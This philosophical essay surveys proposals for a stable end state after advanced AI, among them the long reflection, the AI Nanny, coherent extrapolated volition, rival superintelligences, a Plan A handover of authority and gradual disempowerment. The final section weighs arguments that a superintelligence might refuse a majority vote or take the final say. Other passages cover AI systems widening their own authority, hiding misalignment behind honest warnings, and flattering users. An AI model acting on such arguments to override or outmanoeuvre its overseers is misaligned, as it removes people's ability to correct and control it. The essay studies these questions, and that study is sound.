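Existential security is the first phase of Ord's plan for humanity. The second is the long reflection, when people work out what is valuable before they do anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. The third is achieving humanity's potential. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, lists proposed lengths for the long reflection, from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (the philosopher Will MacAskill).

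*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces interviews in which MacAskill explains the idea. Aristotle was clever and took morality seriously, yet he defended slavery, and MacAskill infers from this that people today are probably making mistakes just as bad. He imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is almost nothing compared with the billions of years that humanity might last.

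MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a broader idea, of which the long reflection is one version. A viatopia is a stopping place that puts society well on its way to a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. People can often recognise a good intermediate state without knowing where they want to end up. For example, teenagers who don't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep their options open.

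MacAskill contrasts this with aiming for a utopia, since past designs for perfect societies mostly look appalling to later generations. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and an ability to avoid war. People would have the means and motivation to reflect on their values, and better arguments would win out over time. Many futures would remain possible, and nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

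The last two items are in tension. Arrangements that nobody can overturn are a form of lock-in, a state in which values or power arrangements can no longer change. Every lasting stopping point locks something in, but it is much safer to lock in procedures for changing course than a particular set of values. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes two ways of locking in values too early. People might hand control to AI systems with hastily chosen values, or use technology to keep themselves or their descendants from seriously considering other values.

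### Could people carry out a long reflection?

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that people couldn't reach the starting point for a long reflection without first making the decisions they were supposed to reflect on. Removing the danger of nuclear war, for example, might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Enhancing people's intelligence so that they reflect better raises the same problem. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* adds that if lowering existential risk nearly always reduces people's freedom to choose later, it may make no sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages.

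The objection rules out any plan to settle every danger first and every question of value afterwards, but the aim still stands because some routes to safety are much easier to reverse than others. Two countries that let each other inspect their data centres can end the arrangement much more easily than a conquered country can undo the conquest.

Stocker also doubts that a reflection would last. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain enough to make breaking the agreement worthwhile, and anyone who expected this would have a reason to go first. To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, a reflection would need a yearly chance of breaking down below about 1 in 95,000. For a million years, the limit is about 1 in 9.5 million. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop people from acting in their own interest for that long.

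Hanson also worries about the power that a reflection would require. He argues that irreversible change is ordinary because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are too expensive to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up in that static world might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could then keep it going for ever.

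Defenders reply that a reflection could allow any change that people could in principle reverse, and forbid only a few drastic steps. A ban on settling space would be much easier to enforce than a ban on social change. But the gradual drift Hanson describes would then continue, and after 10,000 years people might hold values that nobody had chosen through argument.

A shorter reflection would avoid many of these problems. Stocker notes that a planet-sized computer could perform a million times as many mental operations in one second as all humans who have ever lived. If finding the answers only requires enough computing, the reflection might be over in days. But people would still have to build that computer safely, and Stocker doubts that philosophy works like calculation.

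There may also be no answer to find. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that good values can conflict in ways that nobody can resolve. Europeans, for example, have failed for 2,000 years to reconcile the classical ideal of the state with Christian morality. If some disagreements turn out to be permanent, MacAskill suggests a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursue different values, since the universe is large.

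How much is lost by waiting depends on who bears the loss. The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, but Ord estimates in *The precipice* that the loss is only about one part in five billion a year, so a million-year reflection would give up about 0.02% of them. Stocker worries about the roughly 500 generations who would live through a 10,000-year reflection and forgo benefits for the sake of distant strangers. This objection is weaker against MacAskill's version, in which people would start with far better technology than today's and have already dealt with problems like poverty.

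Lukas Gloor, whose work focuses on preventing extreme suffering, thinks people rely too much on later reflection to fix problems. In his view, careful and open-minded people will probably avoid the worst futures if they end up in control, and the greater danger is that something irreversible happens before they are in charge. How people reach a resting point therefore matters at least as much as what they do once they get there.

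### Who would keep the world safe?

Keeping the risk low for centuries may require somebody who can overrule everybody else. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the general term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major features of its territory, such as taxation.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligence, or even a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else. It could also leave people largely alone. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that guarantees security and a few other basic conditions, and that people hardly notice in daily life.

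The great advantage of a singleton is that it can end arms races and other contests that nobody can safely leave, but if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. Today a badly run country may lose ground to its neighbours, its citizens may emigrate, and reformers can point to better countries. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and surveillance might let it last indefinitely.

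The five proposals below differ mainly in how close they come to a singleton. A good resting point would last, end the danger from rivals, let people undo mistakes, avoid locking in values, and be acceptable to most people.

### A permanent human-level ceiling

The most cautious proposal is never to let AI exceed the level of top human experts, whereas Plan A's pause is temporary. A permanent ceiling would leave people with very capable systems that they might still be able to contain, and they could raise the ceiling if it turned out to be a mistake.

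A ceiling of this kind lasts only as long as inspectors can find everyone able to break it, which gets harder as chips and software improve. If, for illustration, the chance of somebody breaking it were 0.1% a year at first and doubled every five years, it would have about a 73% chance of lasting 30 years, 26% of lasting 40 and under 1% of lasting 50. Because the risk keeps rising, such a ceiling would not provide existential security.

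In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that a longer delay to work on alignment lowers the risk from AI but gives other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, more time to build up. He thinks this alone limits a sensible delay to decades rather than centuries.

Forethought reaches a similar view by comparing futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045 and people avoid an AI takeover. It roughly estimates that the 2035 future would be worth 30 to 50% more than the 2027 one, mainly because there would be less danger of a few people seizing power, and 55 to 90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. These estimates depend on political guesses and concern when the technology arrives, not a deliberate ceiling, but they give some reason to think that extra time can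 make things worse.

A permanent ceiling would have a different fault. If most of what humanity could achieve lies above it, imposing it would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes building a guardian to enforce the limit. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. It would help to abolish disease and scarcity, stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would be strongly disinclined to change its own goals or to increase its intelligence quickly. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

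The metaphor is deliberate, since a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a version that would hold back superintelligence permanently. Goertzel dislikes permanent limits on technology. He argues for a guardian because he thinks nobody can halt technology in general, and that smaller and smaller groups will be able to do more and more damage.

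He calls the Nanny mildly superhuman, but also suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above apes. With a gap that large, people could no longer check its judgements.

According to the forum entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel replies that the hardest of those problems is keeping goals intact through radical self-improvement, which the Nanny wouldn't undergo. This is a real advantage, because a system that builds no successors avoids the errors that might accumulate over 50 generations of them.

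But somebody would still have to get the Nanny's goals right at the start, because a system that firmly protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. The Nanny is supposed to stay open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals, but Goertzel admits that it might misread that instruction too.

The Nanny's orders conflict at the handover. It must prevent technologies that could threaten its control, but it must also give way to a more intelligent AI, which could be such a threat. It would need some way to recognise a worthy successor, and the 200 years were supposed to give people time to solve that problem. Asked what happens when the time is up, Goertzel answers, "I have no effing idea", and says that is the point of the delay.

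Even if the design were sound, the Nanny would need a yearly chance of failure below about 1 in 1,900 to have a 90% chance of lasting the 200 years. Few people would welcome the surveillance. Goertzel himself finds the idea rather offensive, but defends it, like government, as something human nature makes necessary.

### One aligned superintelligence

If developers solved alignment, they could let one superintelligence become a singleton, but they would have to decide what it should aim for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the best-known answer, which is that the system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever their wishes would then agree.

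Yudkowsky explains extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and wants to help will see that Fred really wants box B. Extrapolated volition applies the same reasoning to values. If Fred wants to kill Steve, but would be horrified by that wish once his hatred faded, the system shouldn't count the wish.

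The proposal is meant to be a starting point. Yudkowsky distinguishes an "initial dynamic", which works out what arrangement people would choose, from the arrangement itself, which he calls a nice place to live. The system might conclude that people want a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no such system at all, in which case it would shut itself down. He also wants the starting point to avoid irreversible steps. Giving each person a separate AI that granted their wishes would be one, because a collective process could later switch to that arrangement, but the separate AIs could never agree to switch back.

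He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he is unsure that people today should have a veto over the future. Someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage, and a cautious judge might likewise block real moral progress.

The main objections listed in LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* are that such a system would be extremely difficult to build and that human values may not converge even after idealisation. Yudkowsky allows for both. He says the attempt should fail visibly and safely if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate. He also concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final answers, so the programmers' choices could shape the future even if they tried hard to be fair.

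Cortese argues in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (2014) that building such a system would be wrong even if it worked, because no single agent should decide humanity's fate. Yudkowsky's answer is that people would not be handing their destiny to an outside power, since the decisions would come from their own wishes, and that their direct votes would count for more as they grew wiser.

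That answer is only partly convincing. Yudkowsky says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests, because people are too bad at guessing what others want and too fond of interfering. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, but Fred would find it no easier to dispute a superintelligence's account of what his wiser self would want than a politician's. MacAskill would rather have AI systems supply the arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

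Of the proposed stopping points, a single superintelligence depends most on getting the start right. If the safeguards worked, it could end the danger from rivals and leave every other choice open. But if somebody gave it their own values, rivals couldn't challenge it, and it would have every reason to keep those values. Forethought adds that competing moral ideas have less room when a few people hold most of the power, and that people who win such power are probably more likely than most to be amoral or malevolent.

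### Several superintelligences that check each other

Dividing power among several superintelligences would preserve some of the protections that Bostrom says a singleton removes. If one went wrong, others could resist it, and people could compare the societies each one served.

Cortese proposes a version that includes people. Before each round of self-improvement, an AI would have to raise human intelligence to roughly its own level and confirm this with a test, so that nobody became superintelligent relative to anyone else. This would slow self-improvement to the pace at which human brains can safely change, which Cortese admits is much slower than software can. But the proposal works only if every AI follows the rule, because one that skipped the human step would soon be ahead of the others.

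The safety of having several systems instead of one depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Suppose there are five systems, each with an independent 10% chance of hidden misalignment. There is a more than 99% chance that most of them are aligned, but a 41% chance that at least one is misaligned. Five systems are therefore much safer than one if a majority can restrain a bad system, but about four times as dangerous if a single attacker can win. Developers also use similar methods and data, so all five might share the same flaw, in which case having five would offer no protection.

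Several superintelligences also wouldn't necessarily stop improving. Each would have reason to stay ahead of the others, so today's race between companies would continue among them. To end it, they would have to agree on limits and enforce them. If the agreement bound them closely enough to coordinate the whole world, they would count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

### A limited system used once

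The remaining proposal is to build a system that is powerful in one narrow way, use it to end the danger, and then switch it off. The system might find and disable every large cluster of AI chips in the world. Seth Herd's first holder, who blocks everybody else, would be performing such an act. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to design an AI that governs well for centuries.

But a single act doesn't remove what people know. If it destroyed 99% of the world's AI chips and software became six times as efficient each year, then after about two and a half years the remaining 1% could do as much as the old stock. Software would probably improve more slowly with so few chips for experiments, but factories would also be making new chips. To keep the danger away, somebody would have to repeat the act or guard the factories, which would mean running something like a Nanny.

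The act would also be an attack on nearly every country at once. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force can be costly and risky when others still have significant power, and Ord warns that a nuclear state might strike first. Afterwards, whoever carried out the act would have the only system capable of it, and everyone else would have to trust them to switch it off.

### Comparing the five

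The entries in this table are judgements based on these arguments, since nobody has tried any of the five.

| Proposal | Ends the danger from rivals? | Can it last? | Can people undo mistakes? | Avoids lock-in? | Would most people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent human-level ceiling | While inspections work | Probably decades | Yes, by raising the ceiling | Mostly, unless it really is permanent | Plausibly |
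| AI Nanny | Yes, if its goals are right | Goertzel's design allows 200 years | Only if it accepts that it was wrong | Partly, because it must hand over power | Doubtful, given the surveillance |
| One aligned superintelligence | Yes | Perhaps for ever | Only through safeguards built in beforehand | Only if it keeps choices open | Depends on whose wishes it follows |
| Several that check each other | Only if defence beats attack | Unclear | More easily than with one | Better than with one | More likely than with one |
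| Limited system used once | For a few years | No | Not the damage | Yes, if its owners give up their power | Very unlikely |

The human-level ceiling does best on most of the tests but can't last. The single superintelligence can, but it may make its mistakes permanent, because whatever makes an arrangement hard to overturn also makes its errors hard to correct. Somebody sure of the right values should therefore want the lasting arrangement, while somebody in doubt should prefer the reversible one and use the time it gives them to try to resolve that doubt.

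The ceiling's shorter duration matters less if people use that time to prepare something better. In a forum reply about viatopia, Charbel Raphael suggests letting many small societies try different ways of living, while every organisation building superintelligence commits to shared principles such as distributing power and avoiding irreversible lock-in. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill adds that any major new institution for governing superintelligence should be explicitly temporary and need reauthorisation after a set period.

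An expiry date suits an institution that holds power, because people can then get rid of it without having to defeat it. It suits a ban on dangerous systems much less well, because developers could prepare to race as soon as the ban ended. The same treaty could let the inspectors' powers lapse every ten years unless governments renewed them, while keeping the ceiling in force until governments agreed to raise it. But if governments failed to renew the inspections, the ceiling would still apply without inspectors to check whether anyone was obeying it.

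## Would people still be in charge, and do they need to be?

Whichever stopping point people choose, somebody will have to decide when to raise the limit on capabilities, renew inspections or let a system build its successor. By then, AI systems may understand these decisions far better than people do. People could keep the legal right to decide and still have little idea what they were approving.

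### How far above people?

How much that matters depends on how far ahead AI gets. Conitzer sorts the outcomes the October working group imagined into three levels. At the lowest, a stronger version of today's AI would affect the physical world only through existing connections, such as automated laboratories. At the middle level, AI would run factories and robots but still reason in terms people can follow. At the highest, AI would think in concepts people don't have, and people would see the world changing around them without understanding what was happening.

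People could give meaningful approval at the lowest level, and probably at the middle one if they had enough time, because they could ask for the reasons behind any decision. At the highest level the reasons wouldn't help. Conitzer gives the example of a dog whose family is choosing between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey. Even after the move, the dog hardly understands what has happened, let alone what the other country would have been like. People might likewise be unable to tell afterwards whether a decision had been a mistake.

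Keeping AI away from robots and factories would not prevent this. Conitzer mentions the film *Contact*, in which aliens send plans for a machine and people build it without understanding the science. An AI that only gave advice could put people in the same position.

Some people think the highest level can't exist, because human intelligence is universal and people can eventually understand anything. Conitzer doubts this, since physicists have had a century with quantum theory and still lack a good intuition for it. Likewise, an alien might predict the result of every experiment in Newton's physics and never think of the wheel. But engineers use quantum theory to build lasers, so people can use ideas without finding them intuitive. Conitzer isn't sure that anybody has thought much about which level to expect.

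### What would ants approve?

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* looks at the same gap from the more capable side. In its scenario, humans have somehow come to serve ants and try to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In seven invented memoirs, these humans try out different rules.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Simple tasks, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | They never develop medicine, and a disease destroys the colonies |
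| Whatever lets them enjoy killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, and the colonies collapse anyway |
| Study the world, but only pass on information | They can report food and predators but can't explain infection |
| Act on their science, but only in ways that ants recognise | They lead sick ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
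| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They settle other planets to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| Whatever a council decides the ants would want if they understood | They fly some ants at nearly the speed of light |

Several of these rules fail because they limit the humans to things that ants understand, none of which will save the ants from a fungus. The rule about passing on information resembles Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which answers questions and doesn't act. Looser rules let the humans do things the ants can't judge. The ants would surely hate the anteater farms, for example, but will never object because they can't conceive of one.

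The council's method is close to Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred would recognise his diamond once somebody opened box B, whereas an ant could never recognise a spaceship. Conitzer doubts that it is even meaningful to ask what ants want from a spaceship, because an ant that could understand one would be a different kind of creature. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following the humans' idea of what is good for ants.

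The essay assumes that human minds stay roughly as they are. Cortese's plan to raise human intelligence along with AI's would avoid the problem, but progress would be much slower. Conitzer also allows that people might settle for a less ambitious outcome. Ants that live safely on Earth, guarded by a civilisation they know nothing about, have lost little that they would miss.

### Plan A's handover

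Plan A would give AI systems some authority well before they were that far ahead. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander divides government into a policy layer, which is day-to-day government, and a sovereignty layer, which includes control of nuclear weapons. People would keep the policy layer. The AIs would get the final say over the sovereignty layer once people were very certain that the AIs were aligned, which the scenario puts at around 2040. An American president or Chinese leader would go on governing, but if somebody staged a coup and tried to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI controlling them would refuse.

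The purpose of the handover is to make a long wait safe. The main dangers of waiting, such as cheating, a broken agreement or a nuclear war, come from people, and aligned AIs could prevent them. The AIs would then not need to hurry. In the scenario they start an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. Proving that a superintelligence is aligned is harder than proving that an AI at the level of top human experts is. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long.

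Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that he, the researcher Richard Ngo and the people who wrote the plan would all prefer a slower handover than the one in the scenario.

Whether to hand control to AIs depends on how dangerous people are to one another. If people stayed in charge and the chance of a disastrous war or breakdown were 1% each year, the chance of at least one between 2040 and 2100 would be about 45%. A handover that removed this danger would be safer as long as the chance that the AIs were secretly misaligned was below 45%. If the yearly danger were 0.1%, the limit would be about 6%. Alexander's requirement of near certainty that the AIs are aligned is much stricter than either limit, and it should be, because people might recover from a war but probably not from a misaligned system that controlled their weapons.

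It is hard to see how people could become that certain. Nate Soares thinks Plan A is the best concrete vision of a good future so far, but doubts that it would work as written. Mowshowitz reports that Soares expects people who work on alignment with AIs to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people are unlikely to listen.

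Even if the AIs are aligned, people would govern only because the AIs let them. Alexander's nuclear example is an easy case, since hardly anybody wants a coup leader to launch missiles for no reason. An elected president might order a limited strike during a war, postpone an election in an emergency, or cut the power to the AIs' data centres. Somebody would have to decide whether each of these belonged to the policy layer. The AIs could widen their own authority one case at a time if they made these decisions, but leaving them to the president would let a coup leader call the launch a matter of policy.

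### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose their influence without agreeing to a handover. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how small improvements in AI could weaken people's hold on the economy, culture and the state without any system seizing power. Each company or government uses AI because it works better than people do, and the institutions that people rely on gradually stop needing people. This could happen even if every system did what its user asked, since no user is responsible for the combined effect.

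In the economy, AI would replace workers and then decision-makers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages would disappear, but points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, developers could make more copies until pay fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

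Most people own little capital, so they would depend on the government to share the income. In Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, and everybody receives a dividend. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a very comfortable income, but people who live on it would have nothing to fall back on if the government stopped paying, whereas a worker who loses their savings today can still earn.

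AI would produce most of what people read and watch, and might exploit their weaknesses. A way of life that left people unable to work used to be hard to sustain, but it would become easier once the economy no longer needed their work. The critic grants this but replies that people would still choose what to consume. On this view, people would see that those who fell for addictive material were doing badly, and would copy those who were flourishing. But the culture people grow up in shapes what they want and whom they admire, which weakens this reply.

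The critic also describes how the reply could fail. Most people might come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger. Those who wanted the truth would start fewer AI companies, so their share of all wealth would shrink. If they began with half, and their wealth grew 5% a year while everyone else's grew 8%, they would hold about a fifth after 50 years.

The two sides disagree most about the state. Governments have had practical reasons to look after their citizens, who pay taxes, staff offices and fight in armies. Even a dictator needs soldiers willing to fire. If machines did all this work, a ruler could ignore the public far more easily. Plan A's handover would replace one of these checks with an AI that refuses to help a coup, as mutinous soldiers used to.

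The critic agrees that ordinary citizens could lose out, but questions whether the people at the top would. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and governments. If alignment worked, truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose power, and a group that small could agree to prevent it. The critic therefore expects power to concentrate in a few hands. The critic guesses that a future in which alignment works but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

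This leaves open whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. If it served the state as an institution, the people at the top might end up like the British king, who has no say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent. But English kings resisted losing their power. Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II fled the country in 1688, so today's rulers would probably resist too. Everybody else would lose their influence either way, so the distinction hardly matters to them.

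Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that real societies argue, organise and fight back. In Kulveit and colleagues' version of this scenario, every feedback makes the problem worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies also react to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of such advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

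A slow decline gives people time to notice and resist, but they need leverage to resist effectively, and a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the workers. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest in the early years, while most people still have jobs, and weakest in a society like Plan A's in 2036. Expectations could also reduce resistance, since people who believe that AI's rise is inevitable may not bother to resist it.

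### When the system says no to a vote

Alexander says people in Plan A would also have to decide how far the AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. The disagreement over this is clearest when a superintelligence's goals conflict with what a majority wants.

Suppose 60% of a country's voters choose to cool the climate by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The superintelligence that would fly the aircraft expects the spraying to disrupt the monsoon and starve tens of millions of people abroad.

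Supporters of permanent human control would have the system publish its forecast, argue against the plan and then fly the aircraft if the voters insisted. If the forecast is right, the plan does terrible harm, mostly to people who had no vote. Supporters argue that nobody can tell from the outside whether a system refuses because it foresees a disaster or because it has goals of its own, and that people who give up the power to overrule it can't take that power back if they have guessed wrong.

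A milder version lets the system decline a job, as a doctor may refuse to perform an operation, but leaves people free to do it themselves. If no human pilots could still fly an aircraft, though, the system's refusal to fly it would in effect forbid the flight. People would also have little control if the system produced most of the news, because it could change enough minds before a vote that it never had to refuse.

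Sharing authority, as Plan A does, makes the outcome depend on how each decision is classified. Spraying counts as climate policy, which belongs to people, but it might kill more people than a nuclear weapon. A power to delay would be less drastic than a veto. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can hold up most bills for about a year but can't block them permanently. A year's delay to the spraying would do little harm and would give scientists time to test the forecast, but the same power would be far too weak against a missile launch. Democracies already let courts overturn some majority decisions, but judges retire and voters can change a constitution, whereas a system that controlled the weapons could make itself much harder to replace.

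Those who favour deferring to aligned AI would have the system refuse. The critic of gradual disempowerment thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares leaving the big decisions to people with leaving them to a ten-year-old. In the spraying case, refusing saves tens of millions of lives if the system is right.

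A track record could help people judge whether it is. They could count how often its past warnings came true. But 100 correct warnings in a row would still be consistent with an error rate of about 3%, and a misaligned system might give honest warnings until the stakes were high enough. Refusals add nothing to the record, because without spraying, people can't learn whether the monsoon would have failed. The evidence has to come from smaller disputes in which people overruled the system and saw what happened. So even someone who eventually wants people to defer to the system has a reason to begin with years of human control.

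A system that made perfect forecasts could still have the wrong priorities. If voters decided to stop economic growth at a comfortable level, the system might predict the consequences correctly and call them disastrous only because it valued growth more than the voters did. Conitzer thinks deference is more comfortable for people who believe in moral facts, since a superintelligence would probably be better than people at discovering them. But the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. Anyone who would want to overrule the system in that case has a reason not to give it the final say over everything now.
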